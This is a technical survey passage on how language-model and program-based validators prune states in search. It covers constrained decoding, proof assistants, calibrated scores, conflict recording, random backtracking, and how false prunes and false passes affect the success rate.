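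Propagation in this system can also prune states wrongly. In an ordinary constraint problem, the domain contains every permitted value, so an empty domain proves that the state is a dead end. Here the domain contains only the candidates the models suggested, up to 50 per request, so even a deterministic check can reject a state that has a solution. For example, a seven-letter word that neither model listed might have completed the sentence.

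### Rejecting a program before it is finished

Language models write programs one token at a time, and a *constrained decoder* can forbid any token that would make an acceptable program impossible. Nagy and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written "1+2". The decoder rejects "+" as the next token because it would end the second number at 2, which is even. It accepts another "2" because "1+22" can still become "1+221".

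A validator that treated "1+2" as a finished answer would reject a viable state because 2 is even. The same mistake is possible in real code. `1 + myString` looks like a type error because it adds a number to text, but the program may continue as `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers.

The decoder therefore has to test viability. Write ω for the text so far and Φ for the requirement. The text is completable if some continuation ω′ makes the whole satisfy the requirement:

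completable(ω, Φ) = ∃ω′. Φ(ωω′)

To test this, the decoder builds a finite description of all programs that begin with ω. It then removes those that break the requirement and checks whether any are left.

No program can decide this question for every requirement. For type safety in TypeScript, Nagy and colleagues use an approximate test that keeps every well-typed program and removes only some ill-typed ones. Its only errors are therefore false passes, which checking the finished program can catch.

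One experiment tested small models on 72 programming tasks at five randomness settings, for 360 runs per model. With CodeLlama-13B, the number of programs that compiled rose from 259 to 319. This increase shows that the decoder enforces type safety, but a program that compiles may still do the wrong thing.

Even a correct check can leave the model stuck. In one run without type checking, a model declared a value as constant and later tried to change it. A type-checking decoder would have accepted the declaration, since many valid programs begin that way, but it would have forbidden the change. A valid continuation would still exist in theory, but Nagy and colleagues observe that a model in this position usually cannot recover and may write only blank space or comments.

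### Legal proof steps that lead nowhere

A proof assistant, which is a program that checks formal proofs step by step, illustrates what a check of legality leaves out. Suppose a model is using the proof assistant Lean to prove "p or q" from the single assumption that q is true. If the model cites an assumption that does not exist, Lean rejects the step at once.

If the model uses the command `left`, which commits it to proving the first half, Lean accepts it. The step is logically correct because a proof of p would prove "p or q". But the model must now prove p, which does not follow from q. The state is a dead end, yet Lean reports only that one goal remains.

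In this small example, a program could discover the problem by trying every combination of true and false. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide whether a statement is provable for mathematics in general. A search in which only the proof assistant can reject a state will therefore keep many hopeless states. Keeping them loses no proofs, but the search may spend most of its time on goals that a mathematician would abandon immediately.

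### What a check costs

Stepping through a plan takes a few lookups per action. More complex checks can take longer than generating the text. On the hardware that Nagy and colleagues used, CodeLlama-13B needed 81 milliseconds to produce a token without constraints. Checking type safety added 107 to 173 milliseconds, which more than doubled the time per token.

At 81 milliseconds per token, a model would take about 8 seconds to give a verdict with 100 tokens of written reasoning. A program that checks a 20-token line of code at every token would take between 2 and 3.5 seconds. The model might be faster than the program if it answered only True or False, since it would do little more than process the prompt and produce one token.

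*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) measured a still more demanding check. Its decoder uses an automated logic solver to test whether a partial C program can avoid errors such as dividing by zero. The solver usually recognized an invalid continuation within one or two milliseconds, but typically took 1.1 to 2 seconds to confirm a valid one. Between 22% and 25% of the queries had no answer after five seconds.

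This pattern is convenient for pruning because most rejections take very little computation. Queries that the solver can't settle are harder to handle. If the decoder rejects the token in every such case, it will make false prunes, and which states it rejects will depend partly on the speed of the computer. Maghera and colleagues instead accepted the token provisionally and used a later query to confirm or refute the whole text. Similarly, the verifier in *CORE* can return "unknown", in which case the search may keep the decision but must not record a conflict.

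A program can also run its checks less often. Many of the timeouts came in the middle of an expression, where a single letter such as "i" could begin many formulas. The query became simple once the statement was complete, so Maghera and colleagues suggest checking at the ends of statements. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026), a general framework for searching over partial programs, can check either all candidates or only the one that the search has selected to extend. Either way, a violation gives the state a score of zero and ends that branch.

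### Checks that a model writes

Writing a check takes work, and a language model can do some of it. In Thought of Search, which Katz and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model writes code for a type of problem once, and the search then runs that code at every state. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes the two parts: a successor function, which produces the possible next states, and a goal test. An ordinary breadth-first search uses them to explore all states one step away, then all states two steps away, and so on. For the Game of 24, a successor function could look like this:

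```
successors(numbers):
    for each pair a, b in numbers:
        rest = numbers without a and b
        for result in a+b, a-b, b-a, a*b, a/b, b/a:
            if result is defined:
                produce rest + [result]
```

This code cannot use a number twice or get a sum wrong, so the search needs no separate validator for such errors. The search also makes no calls to the model while it runs. Katz and colleagues argued that earlier methods called the model repeatedly and still could not guarantee that their answers were correct or that the search would find a solution if one existed.

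*Successor-Generator Planning* has the model write a third function, which estimates how promising a state is. The model writes it in Rust, whose compiler catches many mistakes before the code runs. If the search uses the estimate only to order states, a poor estimate slows the search but doesn't remove any states.

Kambhampati and colleagues also used model-written critics in a test on travel planning. The models wrote working functions for the fixed requirements, such as staying within a budget, and for several common-sense ones. With light human supervision, they could list which critics the task needed. The loop performed about six times as well as the baselines, although the best earlier result with GPT-3.5 Turbo was only 0.7%.

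Code that a model writes can contain an incorrect pruning rule, and the search will then repeat the mistake wherever the rule applies. This does more damage than a prompted model misjudging one state, which loses the search one branch. But people can read and test the code before the search starts.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, compared three ways of dividing the work on 100 scheduling, packing and puzzle problems with 4,577 instances in all. The model wrote either a complete search program or only the constraints, which it passed to an established solver. It stated the constraints either in Python or in MiniZinc, a language made for the purpose. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the results were:

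| What the model wrote | Instances solved correctly | Returned answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| A complete search in Python | 63.4% | 81.2% |
| Constraints in Python for a solver | 70.2% | 89.3% |
| Constraints in MiniZinc for the same solver | 52.2% | 92.4% |

Some of the complete searches used incorrect pruning rules, and some stopped too early. On a puzzle about fitting small squares into a larger square, one program stopped after a fixed number of steps and returned an answer that put every small square in the same corner.

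Asking the model for speed could lower accuracy. In a problem about printing templates, the model added a limit that it called a valid bound but never proved. The limit excluded the best solutions to some instances, and the share of instances solved correctly fell from 100% to 43%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model should state the problem, the solver should search, and someone should check any shortcut the model adds.

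### Constraints missing from the formal statement

The weak point in this division of work is that a check can enforce only what its formal statement contains, and the model may leave something out. Huang and colleagues add a sentence to the problem with the red, blue and yellow blocks, requiring whoever moves the red block to move the yellow one immediately afterwards. Once red is on the table, the ordinary Blocksworld rules still allow "pick up blue". If the PDDL description omits the new condition, VAL will accept a plan that the full problem forbids.

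Conditions that depend on which block moved last are difficult to formalize because the description needs a new fact to record it. In the experiments, adding a single sentence often halved the share of correct plans. Once the models had corrected their PDDL syntax, missing or incorrect facts of this sort were among the most common remaining errors.

Wang and colleagues traced 750 wrong answers from three models to see how such errors arise. The answers came from the 12 problems that produced the most invalid answers when models wrote Python constraints for the solver. In 38% of the cases, the model had silently left out one or two constraints from a long description. If it encodes only seven of nine constraints, for example, the solver can find a solution that satisfies those seven but violates at least one of the other two.

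More rounds of correction do not fix these omissions, because the code runs without errors and the solver reports success. The omissions caused wrong answers in just under 4% of all runs in that comparison. Newer models may leave out less, but a wrong answer without warning in about one run in 25 is still a serious gap in a method that is supposed to provide a guarantee.

Kambhampati and colleagues expect human experts to review the formal description once for each domain, after which the program can use it for every problem in that domain. This is reasonable for a warehouse that solves similar problems every day, but less convincing for a user who brings a new kind of problem each time. Maghera and colleagues also warn that writing comprehensive constraints by hand is highly prone to error.

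A check that correctly encodes seven of nine constraints and omits the other two will accept some states it should reject, but every state it does reject really breaks a rule. The final answer may therefore be wrong, but the search never prunes a valid solution. A model that judges states directly has no such protection. It has to interpret the same long description at every state, and in experiments by Huang and colleagues, added conditions also hurt the models that planned without any formal description.

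The protection disappears if the model misreads a constraint instead of omitting it. In a problem about a buyer travelling between cities, two models required a visit to every city, although the description allowed the buyer to skip some. In another problem, a model took a fuel cost of zero to mean that no road existed, when it meant that the road was free. If used as pruning rules, both misreadings would consistently reject viable states. Asking a second model to review the rules might not help, because all three models failed on several of the problems.

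Testing the check on solved examples exposes misreadings more easily than omissions. If the check rejects any prefix of a known solution, the formal statement is wrong. Exposing an omission requires an example that breaks only the missing constraint, so whoever prepares the examples must already have noticed that constraint.

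## The case for treating the verdict as evidence that can be revised

Many conditions have no deterministic check, and a language model's verdict on them is often right. Some researchers therefore let the verdict influence the search without making it final. *Hard pruning* removes a rejected state for the rest of the search. In *soft pruning*, the program instead moves a doubtful state down the queue, visits it less often, or sets it aside for a while. The program removes a state permanently only when something more reliable than the model's verdict has ruled out every solution reachable from it.

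### The same scores, used to cut and to order

In the example by Qian and colleagues with 4, 7, 8 and 8, a program that keeps the best two of three states drops the only viable one. Suppose it instead puts all three in a queue and always extends the one with the highest score. With invented scores for the later states, the search could run as follows:

| Turn | State extended | Best new state in the queue |
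|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 8, 12 (score 82) | 4, 7 (score 40) |
| 2 | 2, 7, 8 (score 80) | 7, 16 (score 70) |
| 3 | 1, 4, 7 (score 76) | 4, 6 (score 95) |
| 4 | 4, 6 (score 95) | 24, the solution |

The wrong ranking now delays the solution by two turns instead of losing it. If the model had scored 7 and 16 at 85, perhaps because they add up to 23, the program would have tried that state first and still reached 1, 4 and 7 afterwards. Classical search programs such as A* use estimates this way. As Sharon explains, they add the cost so far to the estimated remaining cost and use the total to decide which state to extend next.

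The queue protects a state only while the search continues. With a limit of two turns, this program would fail just as the cutting program does.

Qian and colleagues also work out when a gap between scores justifies deletion. If a state's average score can differ from its true value by up to L points, however often the model scores it, two equally good states can have scores 2L apart. In the example, errors of 3 points would explain the whole gap between 82 and 76. Errors can also hide 2L of a real difference, so the true values must differ by more than 4L before deletion is sure to be safe. A smaller gap can still help order the states.

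Scoring a state many times averages out random variation but does not reduce L. In a test on route planning with 50 stops, Qian and colleagues averaged 16 scores per candidate. At the decisions they classed as conflicts, the best continuation still ranked about fifth on average, and keeping only the top four candidates discarded it 64.4% of the time.

### From yes or no to a graded score

A queue needs more than True or False. Like the system by Hao and colleagues, a program can read the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" instead of only the word it prints. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, use this as the score of a solution y to a problem x:

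r(x, y) = p("Yes" | x, y, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?")

Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both produce "Yes", but the score keeps them apart. The model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. The program then samples K such pieces of reasoning, v₁ to v_K, and averages the results:

r(x, y) = (1/K) · Σ p("Yes" | x, y, vᵢ)

In one of their examples, a solution uses $10 as the total price of two streaming services, although each costs $10 in the problem. A trained scorer that returned a number directly gave this solution 0.999, while written checks, averaged in this way, gave it 0.0015. A graded score can therefore be as badly wrong as a Boolean verdict, and an extreme score doesn't prove that the model is right.

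The scale can also have more than two levels. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ask for a rating from 1 to 20 and average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. When a model printed only its most likely rating, 27% of comparisons between attempts at command-line tasks ended in a tie. The successful attempt scored higher in 73.1% of pairs when they read one probability, and in 77.5% when they read 20. These were finished attempts, and unfinished ones may be harder to tell apart.

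If a provider hides the probabilities, a program can ask the model the same question several times and use the share of "yes" answers instead, though its answers often repeat the same mistake.

A third way is to train a process reward model. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) use two in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. One produces a score, V, that estimates whether the newest step is correct, given that the earlier ones are. The other produces a score, Q, that estimates the chance that the model will reach the right answer from the current state. They trained Q on the share of ten sampled continuations that reached the right answer. A step that only restates the problem can receive a high V and a low Q.

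Q depends on the model that completes the solution. A viable state can have a Q near zero because the model rarely finds the remaining steps, so a low Q is a good reason to postpone a state but does not prove it is a dead end.

A model can be trained to score states without known answers. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, had a model score the states one step ahead and used the best score, slightly reduced, as the training target for the current state. Training on about 1,500 such examples raised the success rate of a search on 500 simulated shopping tasks from 26.4% to 36.6%. With the much larger GPT-4o as the scorer, the success rate was 40.6%.

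### Where to set the threshold

A program that prunes by a graded score needs a threshold. Suppose it has ten states. The five viable ones score 0.95, 0.85, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.25, and the five dead ends score 0.75, 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Reject states below | False prunes | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.2 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Lowering the threshold reduces false prunes but increases false passes. Only better scores can reduce both at once. Statisticians plot this trade-off as a curve of two rates. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) defines these rates for finished answers as the share of correct answers the verifier accepts and the share of incorrect answers it accepts.

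The best point on the curve depends on what each error costs. If a state is viable with probability p, pruning it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false prune, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false pass. The program should therefore prune only when

p < cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false prune).

If a false prune is 19 times as bad as a false pass, the threshold is 0.05. A plain True-or-False prompt in effect leaves the threshold to the model, so the user can't see what it is.

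The rule works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 5% of the states scored 0.05 are viable. The scores are often not calibrated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes judges whose scores come from next-token probabilities as badly overconfident, and the probability of "Yes" is such a score.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested how closely process reward models' scores match the actual chance of success. They had language models continue partial solutions many times and compared the success rates with the scores. For one widely used reward model, the average gap was 0.10 on solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B to a standard set of competition problems. On harder problems, with a different solver, it was 0.51, and the scores were usually too high. Retraining the reward model's output layer on solutions to 500 other problems cut the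 gap from 0.51 to 0.07.

Calibration does not matter for ranking. Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 would then reject almost every state. It also matters when a program uses the score to decide how much work a state deserves. To have a 99% chance of at least one success, a program needs about

n = log(1 − 0.99) / log(1 − p)

independent attempts. A state scored 0.9 appears to need 2, but if its true chance is 0.2, it needs 21.

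Park and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model that solved 22.6% of the competition problems in one attempt and 47.6% when a scorer chose the best of 64. With the original scores, the program stopped after about one attempt per problem and solved 22.8%. With recalibrated scores, it used 64% of the attempts and solved 46.2%.

Their recalibrated model returns low, middle and high estimates of the chance of success. They use the low estimate so that the program does not stop too soon. A cautious pruning program would use the high estimate and drop a state only if it fell below the threshold.

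### Certified and suspected conflicts

*CORE*, the method that records combinations of decisions that no valid solution contains, makes permanent rejection depend on where the evidence comes from. When its verifier rejects a step, it must return such a combination, called a *conflict core*. If K(s) is the set of decisions in a complete solution s, then C is a sound core when

C ⊄ K(s) for every valid solution s.

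In a Game of 24 with 1, 3, 4 and 6, the program might compute 1 + 3 = 4, then 4 + 6 = 10, then 4 + 10 = 14, and fail. Ordinary backtracking would try other third steps, then other second steps. But an exhaustive check shows that 4, 4 and 6 can never make 24, so the first step alone is the core of the conflict. The program records the conflict and jumps back to that step. It can then find 3 ÷ 4 = 3/4, followed by 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 and 6 ÷ 1/4 = 24.

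*CORE* sorts conflicts into three tiers by how the program knows about them:

1. *Exact* conflicts come from solvers, type checkers and similar programs.
2. *Replay-certified* conflicts may start as a guess, but the program records one only after a sound checker has ruled out every completion that contains it. Seeing one completion fail is not enough, because another might succeed.
3. *Heuristic* conflicts come from a language model or a trained scorer that picks out the likely cause of a failure.

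The first two tiers can prune permanently, but a heuristic conflict should be a soft constraint that expires after a time or awaits confirmation. A recorded conflict prunes more than a verdict on one state does, because it removes every branch that contains the combination. Suppose a model wrongly blamed a failed attempt on 3 ÷ 4, perhaps because fractions rarely help in this game. The only solution for 1, 3, 4 and 6 starts with that step, so a permanent record would make the puzzle unsolvable.

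If the program treated the same suspicion as a soft constraint, it could move states with 3 ÷ 4 to the back of the queue for the next 20 turns. Alternatively, it could pass them to the exhaustive check, which would find the solution and show that the suspicion was wrong. The rule also covers checks that are reliable only for finished work. When an unfinished program fails a test, the verifier in *CORE* returns "unknown", because the missing code may have caused the failure.

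One experiment compared the variants with a 7-billion-parameter model on five tasks in mathematics, planning and programming:

| Variant | Average success | Verifier calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Certified conflicts | 75.9% | 10.9 |
| Soft heuristic conflicts | 74.9% | 14.3 |
| No memory of conflicts | 73.8% | 12.7 |
| *Tree of Thoughts* | 72.5% | 18.6 |

The soft version needed 31% more calls than the certified one. Its success rate was one point lower, a difference that chance could easily produce with 164 to 500 problems per task. The experiment shows that a search can work well with soft conflicts, but not how much harm hard ones would have done, because no variant let the model's suspected conflicts prune permanently.

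### Going back at random

A program can also make every decision reversible. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that write a text step by step, guided by a score for the unfinished text. The goal is to produce acceptable texts in the right proportions, which is harder than finding a single acceptable text. The true value V of a partial text is the chance that the base model will produce an acceptable text if it continues from that point. The program has only an estimate of V, written V̂.

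The usual sampler picks each next step with probability proportional to the base model's probability for the step, times V̂ of the result. It never goes back, and small errors in V̂ add up. In one example, texts consist of the letters a, b and c, all equally likely under the base model, and a text is acceptable if it contains no c. A correct sampler writes a and b equally often. Now suppose V̂ is 10% too high for every text that ends in a. The sampler then writes a 52.4% of the time, a difference too small to notice in ten letters. In 10,000 letters, it typically writes about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000. That is nearly five standard deviations too many, so a correct sampler would almost never produce such a text.

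In another example, the score is accurate but arrives one step late. It gives every possible next step the same value, so it can't guide the usual sampler. But it shows whether the previous step was a mistake, which is useful to a program that can undo that step.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore add backward moves. Their algorithm, VGB, works as follows:

1. Start with an empty text.
2. With probability 1/2, stay where you are for this round.
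3. Otherwise, give each possible next step a weight equal to its probability under the base model times V̂ of the longer text.
4. Give the move back, which deletes the last step, a weight equal to V̂ of the current text.
5. Choose one of these moves at random in proportion to the weights.
6. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds. If the text is then complete, return it; if not, run the procedure again.

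Suppose the current text scores 0.6 and has two equally likely next steps, which lead to scores of 0.3 and 0.1. The forward weights are 0.15 and 0.05, and the backward weight is 0.6, so the program goes back 75% of the time. If the scores were exact, the current score would equal the average of the next ones, and the program would go back half of the time. The extra backward moves correct for a current score that was too high.

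This correction works because the score of a text appears in both the weight for entering it and the weight for backing out of it. If the score is too high, the program enters the text more often but also backs out of it more often. The idea comes from a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for counting and sampling problems.

The main theorem makes two assumptions. The program must be able to score finished texts exactly, and every estimate for an unfinished text must be within a fixed factor of the truth:

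1/(1 + ε) ≤ V̂ / V ≤ 1 + ε.

For texts of H steps, the complete texts that VGB returns then follow the correct distribution to within δ after about

H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

rounds, apart from smaller factors. Estimates that may be half or twice the truth make the search up to 16 times longer but don't bias the result. A second theorem needs estimates that are accurate only on average, but it guarantees less and allows for many more rounds.

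The first assumption excludes the most damaging Boolean verdict, which is False for a viable state. If the program treats that verdict as a score of zero, the estimate is not within any factor of the true value, and the program never enters the state. Random backtracking can correct a score that is too low, but only if the program first converts False into a small positive number.

The experiments were small. In the a-b-c example, with scores learned from data, VGB came closer to the correct distribution than the usual sampler, and its advantage grew with length. In a bracket-completion task, no competing method beat it on both accuracy and variety with the same number of calls to the base model. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct spread of lengths better (an error of 69.8 against 92.2), while the other two measures hardly differed.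 It also wrote more coherent sentences when the letter "e" was forbidden. None of these tasks requires long reasoning, so the results are stronger evidence that the mechanism works than that it would help with planning or mathematics.

To remove an early mistake, VGB must also delete everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the method to models that fill in a text in any order, which can erase only the mistake.

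### Random acceptance on reasoning problems

Fadeeva and colleagues provide the best comparison of soft and hard use of the same scores on reasoning problems. Their program accepts a proposed step with probability (V · Q)^α, where α sets how strongly the scores count. After five rejections in a row, it picks one of the five at random, favouring the better ones. It builds five solutions independently this way and takes a majority vote on the answer.

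The baseline was beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step and drops the rest. The generator was a small mathematics model. The figures are averages over five sets of problems in mathematics, science, everyday knowledge and logic.

| Method | Scores used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no search | none | 47.9% |
| Beam search | V | 46.0% |
| Beam search | V and Q | 53.6% |
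| Beam search with a vote | V and Q | 60.8% |
| Random acceptance with a vote | V and Q | 63.1% |

Beam search guided by step correctness did worse than no search. Most of the later improvement came from adding Q and the vote, and random acceptance contributed the last 2.3 points. Even with random acceptance, lower-scoring steps rarely pass. At the best setting, α = 10, a step with V · Q = 0.72 has a 4% chance of acceptance, and one at 0.5 has a 0.1% chance. The program therefore follows the scores closely within each solution, but it never drops one of the five solutions to make room for another, so one overrated branch cannot displace the others.

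Hard cutting did little harm where the scorer was reliable. On mathematics problems like those in the scorer's training data, beam search with V scored 77.4% and random acceptance 81.1%. On science questions, they scored 44.8% and 70.3%. Generating more candidates can increase the harm, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to belong to an overrated state. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that guided search beat repeated independent attempts at first but lost its advantage as the number of samples grew, especially on difficult or unfamiliar problems.

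### What caution costs

A program that keeps doubtful states must store and extend more states. With a budget of 500 requests per search, the cautious threshold of Qian and colleagues saved about 10% of requests and tokens on average across three domains, far less than aggressive pruning saved at its best. The threshold's guarantee also does not fully cover searches that prune, because Qian and colleagues set the threshold from searches that ran without it, and a program that prunes may reach states those searches never visited.

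Permanently discarding weak steps can also work well. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a beam search that scores each step after its first few tokens and drops weak ones before the model finishes them. This saved significant computation without degrading performance. If a scorer can recognize most bad steps that early, keeping them in a queue has little benefit.

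Delayed rejection also requires more calls to the models. For a text of 32 steps, the H² in the theorem for VGB comes to 1,024 rounds, while a sampler that never goes back needs 32 steps. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of VGB's benefits require more computation.

The scorer can use more computation than the model it guides. In the experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues, a plain majority vote over 25 attempts, with no scorer, reached 56.2%. Random acceptance scored 6.9 percentage points higher but needed about 6.5 times as much computation. When they varied the computation budget on samples from three of the problem sets, random acceptance was among the best methods at nearly every budget, so in these tests the scorer was usually worth the extra computation.

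## Which errors ruin a search

The right pruning threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the harm from each grows differently as a search gets longer. How much worse a false prune is than a false pass depends on the length of the solution, the number of solutions, and whether a later check catches what the validator let through.

### How false prunes multiply

Suppose a problem has one solution, and the search must get M viable states past the validator to reach it. If the validator wrongly rejects each of them with probability a, the path survives only when all M verdicts are right:

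P(path survives) = (1 − a)^M

| False-prune rate | 10 verdicts | 20 verdicts | 50 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

A validator that accepts 95% of viable states sounds accurate, but over 20 verdicts it loses the solution almost two times in three. Solving the formula for a gives the error rate that a target survival rate q allows:

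a = 1 − q^(1/M) ≈ ln(1/q) / M

For 90% survival over 20 verdicts, a can be at most about 0.5%. Over 100 verdicts it can be at most 0.1%.

Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) prove the formula in an appendix to *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, which is mainly about whether a model's verdict depends on how the search reached a state. The proof assumes that the search would find the solution if the validator made no false prunes. The rate a is the chance of a false prune given that the path has survived so far, so the errors need not be independent. However, the formula holds only if a is the same at every step.

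In practice, the validator's error rate probably varies from state to state. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, assume that scores are noisiest early on, when the answer is still far away. But *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that one process reward model became less reliable as the reasoning got deeper. Phua and colleagues show that, for a given average error rate, a path is most likely to survive when the rate is constant. In the extreme case, a validator that is always right on 19 states of a path and always wrong on the twentieth has an average error rate of 5%, but the path never survives.

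The formula also assumes that the search never returns to a pruned state. If the program resubmitted each rejected state once, and the second verdict were independent of the first, a 5% rate of wrong rejections would fall to 0.25%, and the chance that a correct path survives 20 verdicts would rise from 36% to 95%. But a second verdict is rarely independent, as with "agend" in the crosswords.

### More than one way to succeed

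If a problem has R separate paths to a solution and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one path survives is

1 − (1 − (1 − a)^M)^R.

At a false-prune rate of 5% and 20 verdicts per path, five paths raise the chance of success from 36% to 89%.

Paths through a tree usually share their early states, though. If the five paths share their first ten states and then divide, the chance of success is only 59%, because a single false prune among the shared states removes all five. Pruning errors near the root therefore do the most damage, and the validator also has the least of the solution to judge there.

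### Spoiling a perfect oracle

Phua and colleagues tested the two kinds of error separately on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. Each problem had 50 true-or-false variables and about 200 conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The program must find values that satisfy every condition. It sets one variable at a time, fills in any values this forces, and backtracks when a condition can no longer hold.

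They added an oracle, an exact solver that determines at each state whether any solution remains, even if no condition has failed yet. They then introduced random errors into its answers. In one series the oracle rejected some viable states, and in the other it accepted some dead ends.

| Error rate | Solved, with false prunes | Solved, with false passes | Predicted survival of one path with 20 verdicts |
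|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 100% | 36% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 100% | 12% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 100% | 1% |
| 30% | 17.4% | 100% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | under 0.1% |

False passes lost no solutions, even when the oracle accepted half of the dead ends. False prunes did little harm at rates up to 5%, but above that the solve rate collapsed. Some rows come from a single run, but the difference between the two kinds of error is far too large for that to matter. The same pattern appeared on formulas with 100 variables and on graph colouring.

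The search did much better than the single-path equation predicts, even though its solution paths had about 20 branch points on average, because there were multiple solutions. A random formula of this size has about 2⁵⁰ × (7/8)²⁰⁰, or 2,800, solutions on average. Five independent paths with nine verdicts each would give solve rates of 91%, 51% and 19% at false-prune rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, which is close to the measured values. Real paths overlap, so five and nine are effective values rather than actual counts, but they illustrate how extra paths keep the solve rate higher without preventing its collapse as false prunes become more common. A puzzle with a unique solution would have much less protection against false prunes.

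The experiment also shows why a common accuracy measure, the share of rejections that are correct, can mislead. At a false-prune rate of 10%, only 58% of the oracle's rejections were correct, yet the search solved 88.6% of the problems. The measure depends on how many dead ends the search meets. Phua and colleagues found that the false-prune rate on viable states predicted the solve rate better.

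### What good pruning is worth

A program could avoid false prunes by never pruning on a prediction. When Phua and colleagues had the search backtrack only after a condition had failed, it solved 50.8% of the problems and needed 518 backtracks per solved problem. With the perfect oracle, it solved all of them with 1.9 backtracks per problem. They separately count 358 early backtracks triggered by the oracle. The paper doesn't state whether this is per problem or in total, so the reduction in backtracks may be smaller than it looks, but the gain in solved problems is clear either way.

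Rohatgi and colleagues compare judging every step with judging only finished texts. In theory, the gain from judging every step can grow exponentially with the length of the solution. Suppose a model writes an acceptable next step half the time, and a text is acceptable only if all 20 of its steps are. A program that judges only finished texts needs about 2²⁰, or a million, complete attempts. With a perfect verdict after each step, it needs about 40 single steps.

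These figures are upper limits. The oracle solves the rest of the problem each time the program consults it, so outside an experiment there would be no reason to search. When Phua and colleagues trained a small network to predict dead ends, it did not become precise enough, even with more than ten times as much training data. The training examples were mostly easy dead ends, while the search ran into hard ones close to the decisive choices. When the threshold was set to prune aggressively, the solve rate fell almost to zero.

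### When false passes stop being cheap

False passes did no harm in the 3-SAT experiment because the search eventually found every contradiction using exact rules. As in *CORE*, a search with unlimited time and no false prunes never loses a solution. Phua and colleagues prove that false passes then add no more backtracks than there are states in the dead branches the validator failed to cut.

Those branches can be enormous. Every state below a dead end is also a dead end. If each has b children, and the validator passes each child with probability p, one falsely passed state leads to an expected

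(pb)^k

states that are still alive k levels further down. When pb is below 1, the branch tends to die out. When pb is above 1, it grows with every level.

With four children per state, the change comes at a false-pass rate of 25%:

| False-pass rate | pb | Alive 10 levels down | Alive 20 levels down | States in the whole branch over 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 5 |
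| 30% | 1.2 | 6 | 38 | 225 |

Suppose the program can extend at most 500 states, and the validator passes three dead ends before the search turns to the right branch. Exploring those dead ends would take about 15 extensions at a false-pass rate of 20%, but about 675 at 30%. At the higher rate, the program runs out of extensions before it reaches the solution, which looks the same to the user as if the validator had wrongly pruned it.

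Branch sizes vary widely around these averages. At 30%, about six in ten such branches still die out on their own, and the rest grow far beyond the average. Two runs on the same problem can therefore require very different amounts of computation.

In 3-SAT, a variable has only two possible values, so b is 2 and a false-pass rate of 50% gives pb = 1, the point at which dead branches would start to grow. Every false-pass rate in the results table was at or below 50%. The search without the oracle passes every dead end that has not yet broken a condition, so its false-pass rate is 100%. Its solve rate was 50.8%. A language model that proposes ten next steps would need a false-pass rate below 10% to keep its dead branches from growing, unless some other check cuts them off.

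Another of their tests shows that false passes can make a search time out. In a slightly different setup, an exact solver looked ahead from each state but gave up after a fixed number of contradictions. It could prove a state dead or leave the question open, so it made no false prunes. The solve rate rose from 31.1% without lookahead to 79.1% with a limit of 50 contradictions and 80.1% with a limit of 100. With either limit, every remaining failure was a timeout.

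### A false pass at the end

A false pass on an unfinished state wastes work, but on a finished state it gives the user a wrong answer. In 3-SAT, the user can't get a wrong answer this way because the program checks every condition before it stops. If a language model also judges the finished states, no later step corrects its mistakes.

Errors then multiply as false prunes do. If the search reaches n wrong answers before the right one, and the model accepts each with probability p, it returns a wrong answer with probability

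1 − (1 − p)^n.

At p = 5%, a program that finds 20 wrong answers has a 64% chance of returning one of them. A larger search budget can raise this chance because it gives the program time to find more wrong answers.

*Terminal Symmetry as a Carrier of Asymmetric Process Knowledge* (2026) describes a related outcome, "false certification", in which a run finishes with every item ticked off although the result is invalid. In its noise test, a program builds a result step by step and asks a verifier about each action. The verifier accepts invalid actions or rejects valid ones with a probability between 1% and 10%. If it rejects a valid action, the state stays the same and the program can try another. If it accepts an invalid action, the program marks that action as complete and has no later check to catch the error. False acceptances therefore do more harm than false rejections in this design,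 which reverses the usual order.

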